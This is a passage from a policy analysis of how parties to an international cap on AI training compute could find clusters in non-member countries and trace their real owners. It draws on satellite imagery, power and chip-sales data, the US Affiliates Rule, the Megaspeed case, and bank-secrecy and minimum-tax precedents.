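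A third way is to define a company's home state as the one where its senior managers and researchers work, regardless of where it is registered. A company then couldn't change its home state just by registering elsewhere. Manus would still have changed its home state, because it moved its operations, but moving is far more expensive for a large developer with thousands of staff than for a start-up.

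A tail combined with advance notice is probably the most that many states would accept, but it would not cover companies that were never based in a party. The Straits Times expects some Chinese founders to respond to the Manus case by setting up overseas from the first day. A developer founded in a non-party has no former home state to hold responsible for its clusters. If it also builds there, with its own staff and customers, none of the bases in the table applies, and the parties can only try to find the cluster and keep chips from reaching it.

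## Finding clusters in countries that admit no inspectors

A large cluster is much harder to hide than a bank account. A bank can open an account in minutes and move the balance abroad the same day without outsiders noticing, so tax authorities depend on what a haven's banks report to them. A cluster needs a building, a strong electricity supply, cooling equipment, and chips from a handful of companies. Much of the public evidence on finding clusters comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Its *What you need to know about AI data centers* lists what one of the largest sites, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will take: as much electricity as the population of Seattle uses, more land than 450 football pitches, $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers and about two years.

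Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal, which is true of sites like Abilene. But a low cap forbids even runs that need far smaller clusters, and these leave much less to see.

Many owners in a haven would have no reason to hide their clusters. A cluster there breaks no local law, because the country never joined the agreement, and the companies behind the Abu Dhabi campus advertise theirs. Owners have a reason to hide when discovery would harm them, for example if the parties refuse chips to any country that hosts large uncapped runs, or if a party punishes its own companies for building there. In those cases the parties have to find the cluster without access to the site, the host's records or its officials.

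### From a cap to a building

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how hard it is to find clusters of different sizes. They consider 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, think intelligence services could probably locate 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything under 100 to be quite difficult to find. To use these estimates, the agreement's drafters have to know what size of cluster a run cap forbids.

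Under the draft's assumptions of 8-bit precision and half speed, an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), one chip does about 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so finishing a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time takes about 130 chips.

The next step is to estimate how much electricity a cluster needs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network equipment, or about 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis has 200,000 AI chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which works out to about the same power per chip.

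Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent. The table shows the power needed for a 90-day run at both rates.

| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed | Power with H100s | Power at Omaha's projected 2028 ratio | MIRI draft's estimate for that size |
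|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 0.2 MW | 0.06 MW | between unclear and quite difficult |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | 2 MW | 0.6 MW | unclear |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | 20 MW | 6 MW | probably findable |
| 10^27 FLOP | 130,000 | 195 MW | 57 MW | hard to hide |

The power figures leave out most of the cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a whole site's peak power draw is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment if a company like Google runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. But the figures could be too high for a site with only the newest chips, because Omaha's 2028 ratio averages old and new ones. If Google keeps all its old chips, the ones it adds will draw only about 0.22 kW per H100-equivalent, so a site with only the newest chips could need half the power in the fourth column.

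A developer can also use a smaller site by training for longer. Over a year instead of 90 days, the 10^26 FLOP run needs about 3,200 H100s and 5 MW. Smaller runs can finish quickly on a large cluster. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days. If the parties find a cluster of that size only after its owner has switched it on, they are probably too late to stop a forbidden run. They would need to find it during construction, which takes 18 to 30 months for most data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 130-chip cluster may need no construction, because its owner can put it in an existing building.

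### What a small country can power

A haven's electricity supply limits what it can host, and its electricity use can reveal it. A bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, draws 700 MW, about as much as 300,000 American homes, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. At that rate, the 10^27 run in the table would need as much power as about 84,000 homes, which people in a country of half a million would notice in their electricity bills and perhaps in power cuts. The 10^25 run would need only as much as about 840 homes, which would be much harder to notice.

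Suppose a small country has 500 MW of generating capacity and can spare a tenth of it. Ignoring cooling, 50 MW would run about 33,000 H100s, enough for 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At Omaha's projected ratio, 50 MW would run about 114,000 H100-equivalents and reach almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The country's grid therefore couldn't support a 10^27 FLOP run in that time, although it would come close by 2028. It would hardly restrict a 10^24 FLOP run.

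The host could build new power stations for the cluster. Trinidad and Tobago, for instance, could add to its gas-fired plants, and xAI ran part of the Memphis site on gas turbines. But turbines are large, they need fuel, and analysts can count them from above, so adding them would make the host easier to notice. Before the agreement starts, drafters could list the spare generating capacity of each likely haven to identify which countries could support a large run and where a new power station deserves a closer look.

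### Looking from above

According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most revealing of these at big sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that the chillers that keep billions of dollars of hardware from overheating are hard to hide.

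Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from the same equipment. They identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite photograph, count the units and their fans, and look up how much heat a unit of that size can remove. They multiply this by the number of units to get the total cooling, then divide by an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting, to get the power of the computing equipment. At one building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matches the permit. Where other figures were available, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of them. It has also made larger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 GW for a single building, which they recognised as unrealistic.

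Estimating the size of a known site is easier than discovering one. Analysts usually narrow the search with other information before turning to satellite images, as Epoch AI describes doing when it found a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi. The New York Times had reported that Amazon was building there, and the analysts knew the county, so they didn't have to search the whole country. They scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on large buildings, and compared them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

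The Federation of American Scientists also found, in case studies of Memphis and of Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, that satellite photographs are better for following the construction of data centres than for finding them. In Ajman, the company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in October 2024. An image from May 2024 shows only two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units, which could have been the start of many kinds of building. The images were more useful once people knew what the site was. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

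Images of a small country would be cheap enough to allow a search. The Federation reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing 5,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Trinidad and Tobago, would cost $75,000 at the bottom of that range and perhaps $1.5 million near the top. Photographing Brazil would cost over $100 million even at the lowest price, and analysts would need to repeat the search as new buildings went up.

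Aeroplanes and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as above, but unlike satellites they need a state's permission to fly over it. Residents of Memphis learned from a chartered flight in spring 2025 that xAI had 35 gas turbines on a site where its permits covered 15. They could do this because anyone can charter a flight over Tennessee. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a state can close its airspace, and the states most able to run a large hidden cluster are also the most likely to close theirs.

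### Where the estimates hold

The MIRI draft's detection estimates are judgements, and two sets of results now allow a partial check on them. Koopmanschap and Barten drew on a test of software by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images as data centres or other buildings. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

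Four is a tiny sample, and the hit rate doesn't measure how many hospitals and factories the software would wrongly flag. Still, a drop near 10 MW has a physical explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that at about that size a data centre usually needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

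Like the MIRI draft, they conclude that outsiders can mostly find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. They note that the 10,000 figure is based on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a country does try, they don't think the parties can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

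The other evidence is Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which Epoch AI estimated on 6 November 2026 to cover 45% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 78%. This is a floor on what a modest team can find with public sources, not a detection rate, because the team mostly looks for the biggest sites, concentrates on the United States, and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. Epoch AI reports that it misses many sites under 100 MW, which together could hold a significant share of compute. Clymer's software began to fail at a tenth of that size, but it only had to judge images of particular places, while Epoch AI has to find the places first.

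Cooling equipment is also a less reliable sign of an AI data center because one common Amazon design can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

Whether outsiders can see a site depends on how many megawatts it draws, but a cap is set in FLOP, and the relation between the two changes every year. At 1.5 kW per chip, a 10 MW site holds about 6,700 H100s and can do 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days or about 2 × 10^26 in a year. At Omaha's projected 2028 ratio, it holds about 23,000 H100-equivalents and can do 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days or about 7 × 10^26 in a year. Satellites could therefore detect violations of a run cap of 10^27 FLOP for a few years, at least by a developer that made no special effort to hide. They already cannot do this for a cap of 10^25 or 10^24.

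Existing proposals fall on both sides of that line. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four that set a strict limit on training runs. Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre each set it at 10^27 FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and the MIRI draft at 10^24. The lower limits leave a margin for future efficiency gains, but they also forbid clusters that nobody can expect to spot by satellite.

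Violations of a stock cap are easier to detect, because small sites matter only if there are many of them. Suppose each site of 1,000 H100-equivalents had a 5% chance of discovery. Someone who wanted to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents would need a hundred such sites, and if the chances were independent, the probability that the parties found at least one would be 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. But someone who wanted to break a 10^24 run cap would need only one site, smaller than any of these, and would go undetected at least 95% of the time.

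### Heat and electricity

Once a photograph has shown that a site exists, a thermal image can show that it is working. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine, at 3.5 metres per pixel, in which the busy cooling systems and substations stand out. SatVu sells such images and chose a known site seventy times larger than 10 MW, so the release doesn't show that the method works on small or unknown sites. Thermal imaging also depends on where the heat goes. Teague and colleagues concluded that it would probably miss a working underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water, though they consider such sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty.

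A thermal search would also pick up bitcoin mines like the one at Rockdale by mistake. Like an AI cluster, a bitcoin mine draws a great deal of power day and night and releases it as heat, but its machines can't train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. An inspector could tell the two kinds of site apart in minutes, but without one the parties would need other evidence, such as a record of which machines the owner bought.

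Electricity meter data would help, since data centres' power use hardly varies, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But the utility holds that data, and in many possible havens the government owns the utility. Outsiders can still see the electrical equipment. In Memphis, analysts knew from the local utility that one new substation could supply 150 MW. They saw another of about the same size and inferred that it could supply the same amount. The utility later confirmed that xAI was to get a further 150 MW. The inference relied on a figure the utility had published, and a haven's utility might not publish one.

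Scher and colleagues also suggest checking other large users of power, for example by sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted it into a data centre. In a country outside the agreement, analysts would have to rely on photographs of the smelter.

Power data is also less useful for finding smaller clusters, because more ordinary customers use similar amounts of power. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a probable undercount. An intelligence agency could examine that many sites one by one. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 MW, roughly the size of a 100-chip cluster, and millions of mid-size businesses use a similar amount of power.

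### Papers, sales and people

In the United States, building permits are among the best sources on data centres. Local governments require an air-quality permit for the diesel generators, and the application often gives the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and sometimes plans of the buildings. Epoch AI used documents like these to check its estimates for the Abilene site. Six independent sources gave figures of 139 to 190 MW for each building there. The rules on publishing permits vary between local governments, and even more between countries. A government that wanted to shelter a cluster could keep its permits private. Public records are therefore most complete for countries where the parties would have inspectors anyway.

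Chip sales records don't have this weakness, because manufacturers and distributors hold them, and most of these companies are in countries likely to join the agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain is narrow and that many smaller sites may in future be able to train a model together. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment, whose sales could reveal a hidden site even if its chips were smuggled.

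Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to their owners through public sources. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to unidentified owners in China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. They expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

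A million chips is about 5% of the total, so a stock cap might still work without covering them. But they are enough for thousands of simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

The records also lose accuracy after the first sale, because customers may resell the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The owner's name doesn't show where the chips are either, since a company with sites in six countries can receive its chips in one and install them in another. The MIRI draft's 14-day notice of transfers would help with chips still in a party's territory, but not with those already abroad.

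The remaining source of information is people. Abilene needed thousands of construction workers, and even a secret government project employs technicians, electricians and researchers who may talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, a size at which they expect satellites and power data to reveal nothing. They don't test this, and one of their reasons applies poorly to a haven. They expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would sign such an agreement only if people were widely worried about AI. In a country that refused to sign, fewer people may share that worry, and a technician there would be reporting something legal. Foreign staff are a better prospect. An engineer from a party to the agreement who works on a forbidden run abroad may be breaking the law at home, and the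 parties could offer immunity for information. Small clusters, however, have fewer staff who could report them.

Intelligence agencies can combine all of this with intercepted messages and agents on the ground. Scher and colleagues think the agencies probably know where the large data centres are already. Outsiders and most members of an agreement cannot check how small a data centre must be to escape the agencies' notice. If the United States told the other parties that a non-party had a hidden cluster of 2,000 chips, they would have to trust the claim or disregard it. The parties could reduce that problem by agreeing in advance what public evidence should accompany an accusation, such as dated images and sales records.

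Baker and colleagues think satellite images and open sources are most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Even then, they expect well-hidden sites with strong security to be hard to detect. For clusters too small for intelligence services to find, Scher and colleagues rely on domestic authorities, who can demand declarations, question technicians and search buildings. A haven's authorities would do none of this for the parties, so the MIRI estimate of "unclear" at 1,000 H100-equivalents is probably too hopeful there.

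Combining weak sources may help with the smaller sites. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes borrowing from anti-money-laundering work, in which investigators piece together scattered records. It mentions a tool that the author's acquaintances built for searching Ukraine's public procurement records to estimate the country's compute. The proposed method is untested and would work best where governments make their purchases public.

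### The building and its user

Even a perfect photograph of a data centre does not show who owns or uses it. In Omaha, where nobody is hiding anything, Epoch AI knows that Google owns the chips, but lists the user as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with the note "speculative". AI companies often rent from larger firms, and Epoch AI says the arrangement at any given data centre is often secret, so even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use.

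The parties can estimate a cluster's size from its electrical power alone. But to count a cluster in a non-party country against anyone's cap, they also need to know which company is behind it, and images give only a few clues, such as a building that matches one company's usual design.

Satellite pictures may make a cluster's location obvious without showing which company is behind it. A government that can compel a bank can get the name of an account's owner from the bank's files, but the paperwork naming a cluster's owner is in a country that doesn't have to share it with the parties. A shell company can also hide the owner of a data centre as well as it hides the owner of an account. Renting makes the user even harder to identify, since the customer sends its work over a network and never visits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that renting abroad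 could get around checks that rely on the location or shipment of hardware. Satellite pictures would look the same whether the customer was a local bank or a developer from a party that had used up its allowance.

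## Tracing the owner behind shell companies

An investigator who has found a cluster in a non-party works upwards from the building to whoever controls it. There are usually five steps:

1. The operator runs the machines. If it rents out compute, it probably advertises, because it needs customers.
2. The leaseholder rents the space. Many data-centre owners supply only the building, power and cooling, so the lease names the company that brought the chips.
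3. The chip buyer is the company on the manufacturer's or server maker's invoice.
4. The shareholders appear in the register of the country where the buyer is incorporated. If a shareholder is itself a company, the investigator has to go to another register, perhaps in another country.
5. The controller is whoever makes the decisions. Share registers often miss this, so investigators rely on loan agreements, contracts and interviews.

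Even if a haven refuses to hand over the lease, the sellers have copies of the invoices. But an invoice records only what the buyer told the seller. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) sets out charges that three officers of the Aperia Group lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that a company in the group would be the servers' end user.

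### Where the tracing stops

An agreement has to say how far up the chain of ownership the parties must trace. A test based on the registered owner checks only the name on the title, so a developer can evade it with a shell company. A stricter test follows the chain upwards for as long as one shareholder holds more than half of the company below, but a developer can avoid it by keeping half or less.

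Small changes in the wording of an ownership test can change which chips count. In State A's ledger, A's companies own half of a 60,000-chip joint venture, and a local partner owns the other half. Those chips count if the test is "at least half" but not if it is "more than half".

A third test adds stakes together. Suppose three companies from State A hold 20%, 20% and 15% of the firm that owns a foreign cluster, and a local partner holds 45%. None of the three has a majority, but together they hold 55%, so the test counts the cluster against State A. They could still escape the test by selling six percentage points to the partner, which would reduce their combined stake to 49%.

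Any ownership test with a threshold gives odd results for long chains of companies. If company A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, an "at least half" test applied link by link assigns C to A, though A's real share of C is only a quarter. If A instead owns 49% of B, and B owns all of C, the test doesn't assign C to A, though A's real share is now 49%. Multiplying the percentages down the chain gives the true share in both cases. That works well for a stock cap, where a party can be counted as holding 49% of a cluster's chips, but a run cap needs a yes-or-no answer on whether the cluster belongs to the party.

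All these tests count shares, but lawful businesses often separate shares from control. Maase (2026), a Cayman Islands company listed on Nasdaq, reports that it has no operations of its own and relies on contracts with a company in Chongqing. The contracts include an option to buy shares, an exclusive cooperation agreement, pledges of shares and a power of attorney from the shareholders. A listing document filed with HKEX, which runs Hong Kong's stock exchange, describes one company holding the voting power over certain shares while another keeps the right to profit from them and sell them. One man controls 53.87% of the votes in that business through a trust and several companies.

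A developer could use the same tools abroad. A local partner would hold 60% of the shares, and the developer would lend the money, appoint the manager and keep an option to buy the partner out for a token sum.

A test of control in fact would catch this, because it is based on who can appoint managers, veto decisions or take over the assets. But it depends on judgement. Honest companies may not know in advance how they will be classified, and dishonest ones can leave the important agreement out of the files.

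The last test is the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters. BIS uses it in the remote-access rule of November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Headquarters are a better guide than registration. Alibaba Group Holding, the parent of the Chinese technology group, is registered in the Cayman Islands, so a test based on registration would count its clusters against a territory where it hardly operates.

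| Test | What investigators need | How a company avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered owner | the name on the title | puts the chips in a shell company |
| More than half of shares | every share register in the chain | cuts its stake to half or less |
| Aggregated stakes | the same, for every shareholder | sells shares until its side is below the threshold |
| Control in fact | contracts, loans and witnesses | hides the side agreement |
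| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | the whole chain, and where the top managers work | moves its headquarters or puts an outsider at the top |

A drafter can combine the tests by using the share test for easy cases and a control test for companies that fall just short of the threshold and depend on one foreign lender, customer or manager. The treaty also needs a rule for when the top of the chain is a person. A person has no headquarters, so the obvious substitute is residence.

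### The US Affiliates Rule

The United States adopted an aggregated ownership test in September 2025 but has since kept it suspended for all but about six weeks. Foreign companies on the BIS Entity List need a licence to receive American goods. Before the Affiliates Rule, a subsidiary that BIS had not named could keep buying even if its parent was on the list. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule extends owners' restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by companies on the list or by affiliates already covered. Stakes are added together, so 30% and 20% held by two listed companies are enough.

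The rule depends on ownership, not control. If a listed company runs a business through board seats or management rights but owns less than half of its shares, the business does not automatically fall under the rule. BIS modelled the test on one the US Treasury has long used for financial sanctions, so banks and exporters already knew how to apply it.

Two details would be useful in a treaty. When several listed companies own a business together, the business is subject to the restrictions on its most restricted owner, even if that owner has a smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. A treaty could adopt the same default, so that an owner gains nothing by hiding the size of its stake.

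A stock cap would also need a rule for assigning jointly owned clusters, which an export rule doesn't need. If companies from party A own 30% of a foreign cluster and companies from party B own 20%, the parties together hold half, and the treaty must specify whether the whole cluster counts toward A's cap or each party counts its share.

The rule's history suggests that such a test may not last. The United States suspended the rule under a trade truce, in return for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and the rule is set to return automatically the next day (Federal Register, 2025). BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications over the year, not counting the much larger number of ownership checks.

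The rule did not return, because on 9 November 2026 BIS published an extension of the suspension through 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended the truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) adds that BIS has neither withdrawn nor substantively revised the rule, so its requirements will come back after that date unless BIS acts again. An ownership test is easy to lose if one government can trade it for minerals, so a treaty could require the consent of all parties, or at least of its governing body, before anyone suspends the test.

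### Megaspeed

The current dispute over chip diversion centres on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider and Nvidia partner with subsidiaries in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. US officials have investigated since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that the US government's joint statement of 16 November announced no charges, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

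Megaspeed's chain of owners looks simple in public records. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 the developer sold it to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, and a businesswoman named Alice Huang joined the board, according to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* (2026). Huang Le is her Chinese name. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025* (2026) reports that C4ADS, a Washington research group that reviewed the corporate records, told Reuters she became the controlling shareholder at that time.

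By November 2023, Alice Huang had left Megaspeed's board and all her shares had gone to an entity owned by Singaporean businessman Tan Yong Pong, according to an Associated Press report in Head Topics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). The current owner on paper is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. It holds all of Megaspeed's shares, and the two companies list the same two officers, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). After the change of owner, Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

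The dispute is over who ran Megaspeed after November 2023. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described Huang as the company's then chief executive, chairperson and "one of its key controllers", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025, almost two years after her last day on the board. Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying she was still the boss.

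Trade records also link Megaspeed to VFO, a Hong Kong firm that Huang owned and that supplied Nvidia-branded networking equipment. The Straits Times found that Megaspeed's Indonesian or Malaysian subsidiary was listed as the buyer in 100 of 105 trade entries for VFO. It also found 13 other entries for goods going from the Indonesian subsidiary back to VFO. An accounting professor told the newspaper that such dealings are not inherently illegal but can create conflicts of interest.

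None of this proves that she owned Megaspeed. A chief executive can run a company for someone else, and "controller" could refer to an executive or an owner. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they could not show she had committed an offence. But they concluded that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, and the authorities gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

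A lender can also end up with a company's chips without appearing in its share register, if the company pledges them as security and then defaults. In 2024 Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. Speedmatrix pledged its equipment and intellectual property as security, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

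The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL Power said it was "completely untrue" that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

The tests place the same chips in different countries:

| Test | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
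| Location | Malaysia | the building is in Johor |
| Registered owner | Malaysia | Speedmatrix pledged the equipment as its own |
| Ultimate parent | Singapore | Swiftdata owns Megaspeed, which owns Speedmatrix |
| Control in fact | disputed | Tan on paper, Huang according to critics, Apex's rights as lender unknown |
| Use | China, if The New York Times is right | reported use by Alibaba |

If China had joined a cap and Malaysia and Singapore had not, these chips would count toward a country's limit only if the rules were based on who used them, or if there were proof of Chinese control.

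On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies on the Entity List. It had to name each subsidiary because the Affiliates Rule was suspended. By naming them, BIS also did not have to prove who owned what, because the standard was a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

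One of the seven, MSFusion in Malaysia, shows why that can matter. Megaspeed listed it as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 its only shareholder was a Cayman Islands company. In The Straits Times' *Malaysian firm MSFusion, on US trade blacklist, denies equity links*, MSFusion says that it has no equity relationship with Huang, operates separately from Megaspeed and is not controlled by any outside party. An ownership test would cover it only if somebody could show who is behind the Cayman company. Naming companies also takes time. The US investigation was already about two years old when the seven were named, and Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025.

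The investigators also had trouble getting records from each other, although Singapore and the United States have friendly relations and working company registers. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 and learned of Washington's interest only when US officials came for an inspection that June. Its ministry says it repeatedly asked the United States for help getting information from the California server maker Supermicro and received little. *Spies and silicon chips* (Abbugao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AFP reporters visited the offices of Megaspeed and Speedmatrix and found no staff at either.

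### Registers of real owners

A beneficial-ownership register lists the people who ultimately own or control a company, so investigators don't have to trace the chain of ownership each time. Since 2016 British companies have had to name anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes or has significant control in some other way. But in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened such registers to the general public, and in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their owners to it.

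Companies usually write their own entries, so a register's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who file. A person who holds shares for someone else can enter their own name as the owner.

The parties could run an ownership register for compute without the haven's help, because they control most of the chips. Sellers in party countries would accept orders only from buyers that had filed the names of their shareholders, lenders and managers with the treaty's technical body and promised to report changes. Buyers could still lie, but they might then be prosecuted for deceiving a supplier, even in a non-party with no interest in the cap. Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but the Aperia officers face fraud charges there over what they allegedly told their suppliers.

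A register would do little about chips that buyers already have. It would also miss resales unless each new buyer had to file, and a haven has no reason to require that.

### What bank treaties did to deposits

Tax authorities have tried for decades to get past foreign secrecy, and economists have measured the results. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman's 2014 study *The End of Bank Secrecy?* examined a crackdown by the G20 group of large economies. In 2009 the G20 pressed each tax haven to sign at least twelve treaties agreeing to provide bank information on request. By the end of that year the havens had signed more than 300.

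Johannesen and Zucman used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on the deposits that residents of each country held in each haven. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty and pairs that didn't. A treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, reduced French residents' deposits in Switzerland by about 11%. Depositors mostly moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their country instead of taking it home, and the total in all havens stayed roughly the same.

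The deposit figures assign each deposit to the country of its direct holder, even when that holder is a shell company. If a French saver puts a Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian company, the figures count the deposit as Panamanian. Some of the measured fall may therefore be money that never left the bank.

The Common Reporting Standard closed many of these gaps. More than 100 jurisdictions have joined, and their banks report foreigners' accounts every year without waiting for a request. When an account belongs to a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must also identify the people who control the company. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found in their 2020 paper *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by 11.5%. Their results also suggest that the United States, which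 did not join, was becoming an attractive place for the money.

The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households' offshore financial wealth was about 10% of world GDP in 2022, the same as a decade earlier. But only about a quarter of it escaped tax, whereas most of it had ten years before. So broad coverage worked much better than a patchwork of treaties, even though a large country stayed out.

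Compute most resembles bank deposits in its paperwork, because a company can transfer the title to a cluster almost as fast as a depositor can move money. The parties should therefore expect the names on the titles to change soon after they agree on an ownership test, and they should use the owners recorded on a date before the test is announced.

### Collecting from the parent

The global minimum tax takes a different approach to companies that book profits in havens. Participating governments agreed that large multinational groups, with annual revenue of at least €750 million, should pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. If a subsidiary in a haven earns €100 million and pays 3%, the shortfall is

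(15% − 3%) × €100 million = €12 million

before a deduction for staff and buildings. The haven may collect this itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the ultimate parent's home state collects, and if that state doesn't either, other states where the group operates can share the amount among themselves. The haven can't save the group any tax by abstaining, so it may as well take the money.

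This design could work for a stock cap. If a host did not count a cluster, the parent's state would have to count it, and if that state was outside the agreement, the parties where the group did business could make the group give up capacity there. The design doesn't work for a run cap. A government can collect a missing €12 million anywhere, but making a group give up capacity elsewhere can't undo a training run that has already finished.

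The design also depends on the parent's state taking part. In January 2026 the countries that negotiate these rules agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement, which exempts groups with an American parent from the parent-state rule and the shared backstop from the start of that year, on the ground that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Their subsidiaries still owe a domestic top-up tax if the host country has one. In a haven without one, only American rules apply. The deal followed the drafting in Congress of a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the backstop to American companies.

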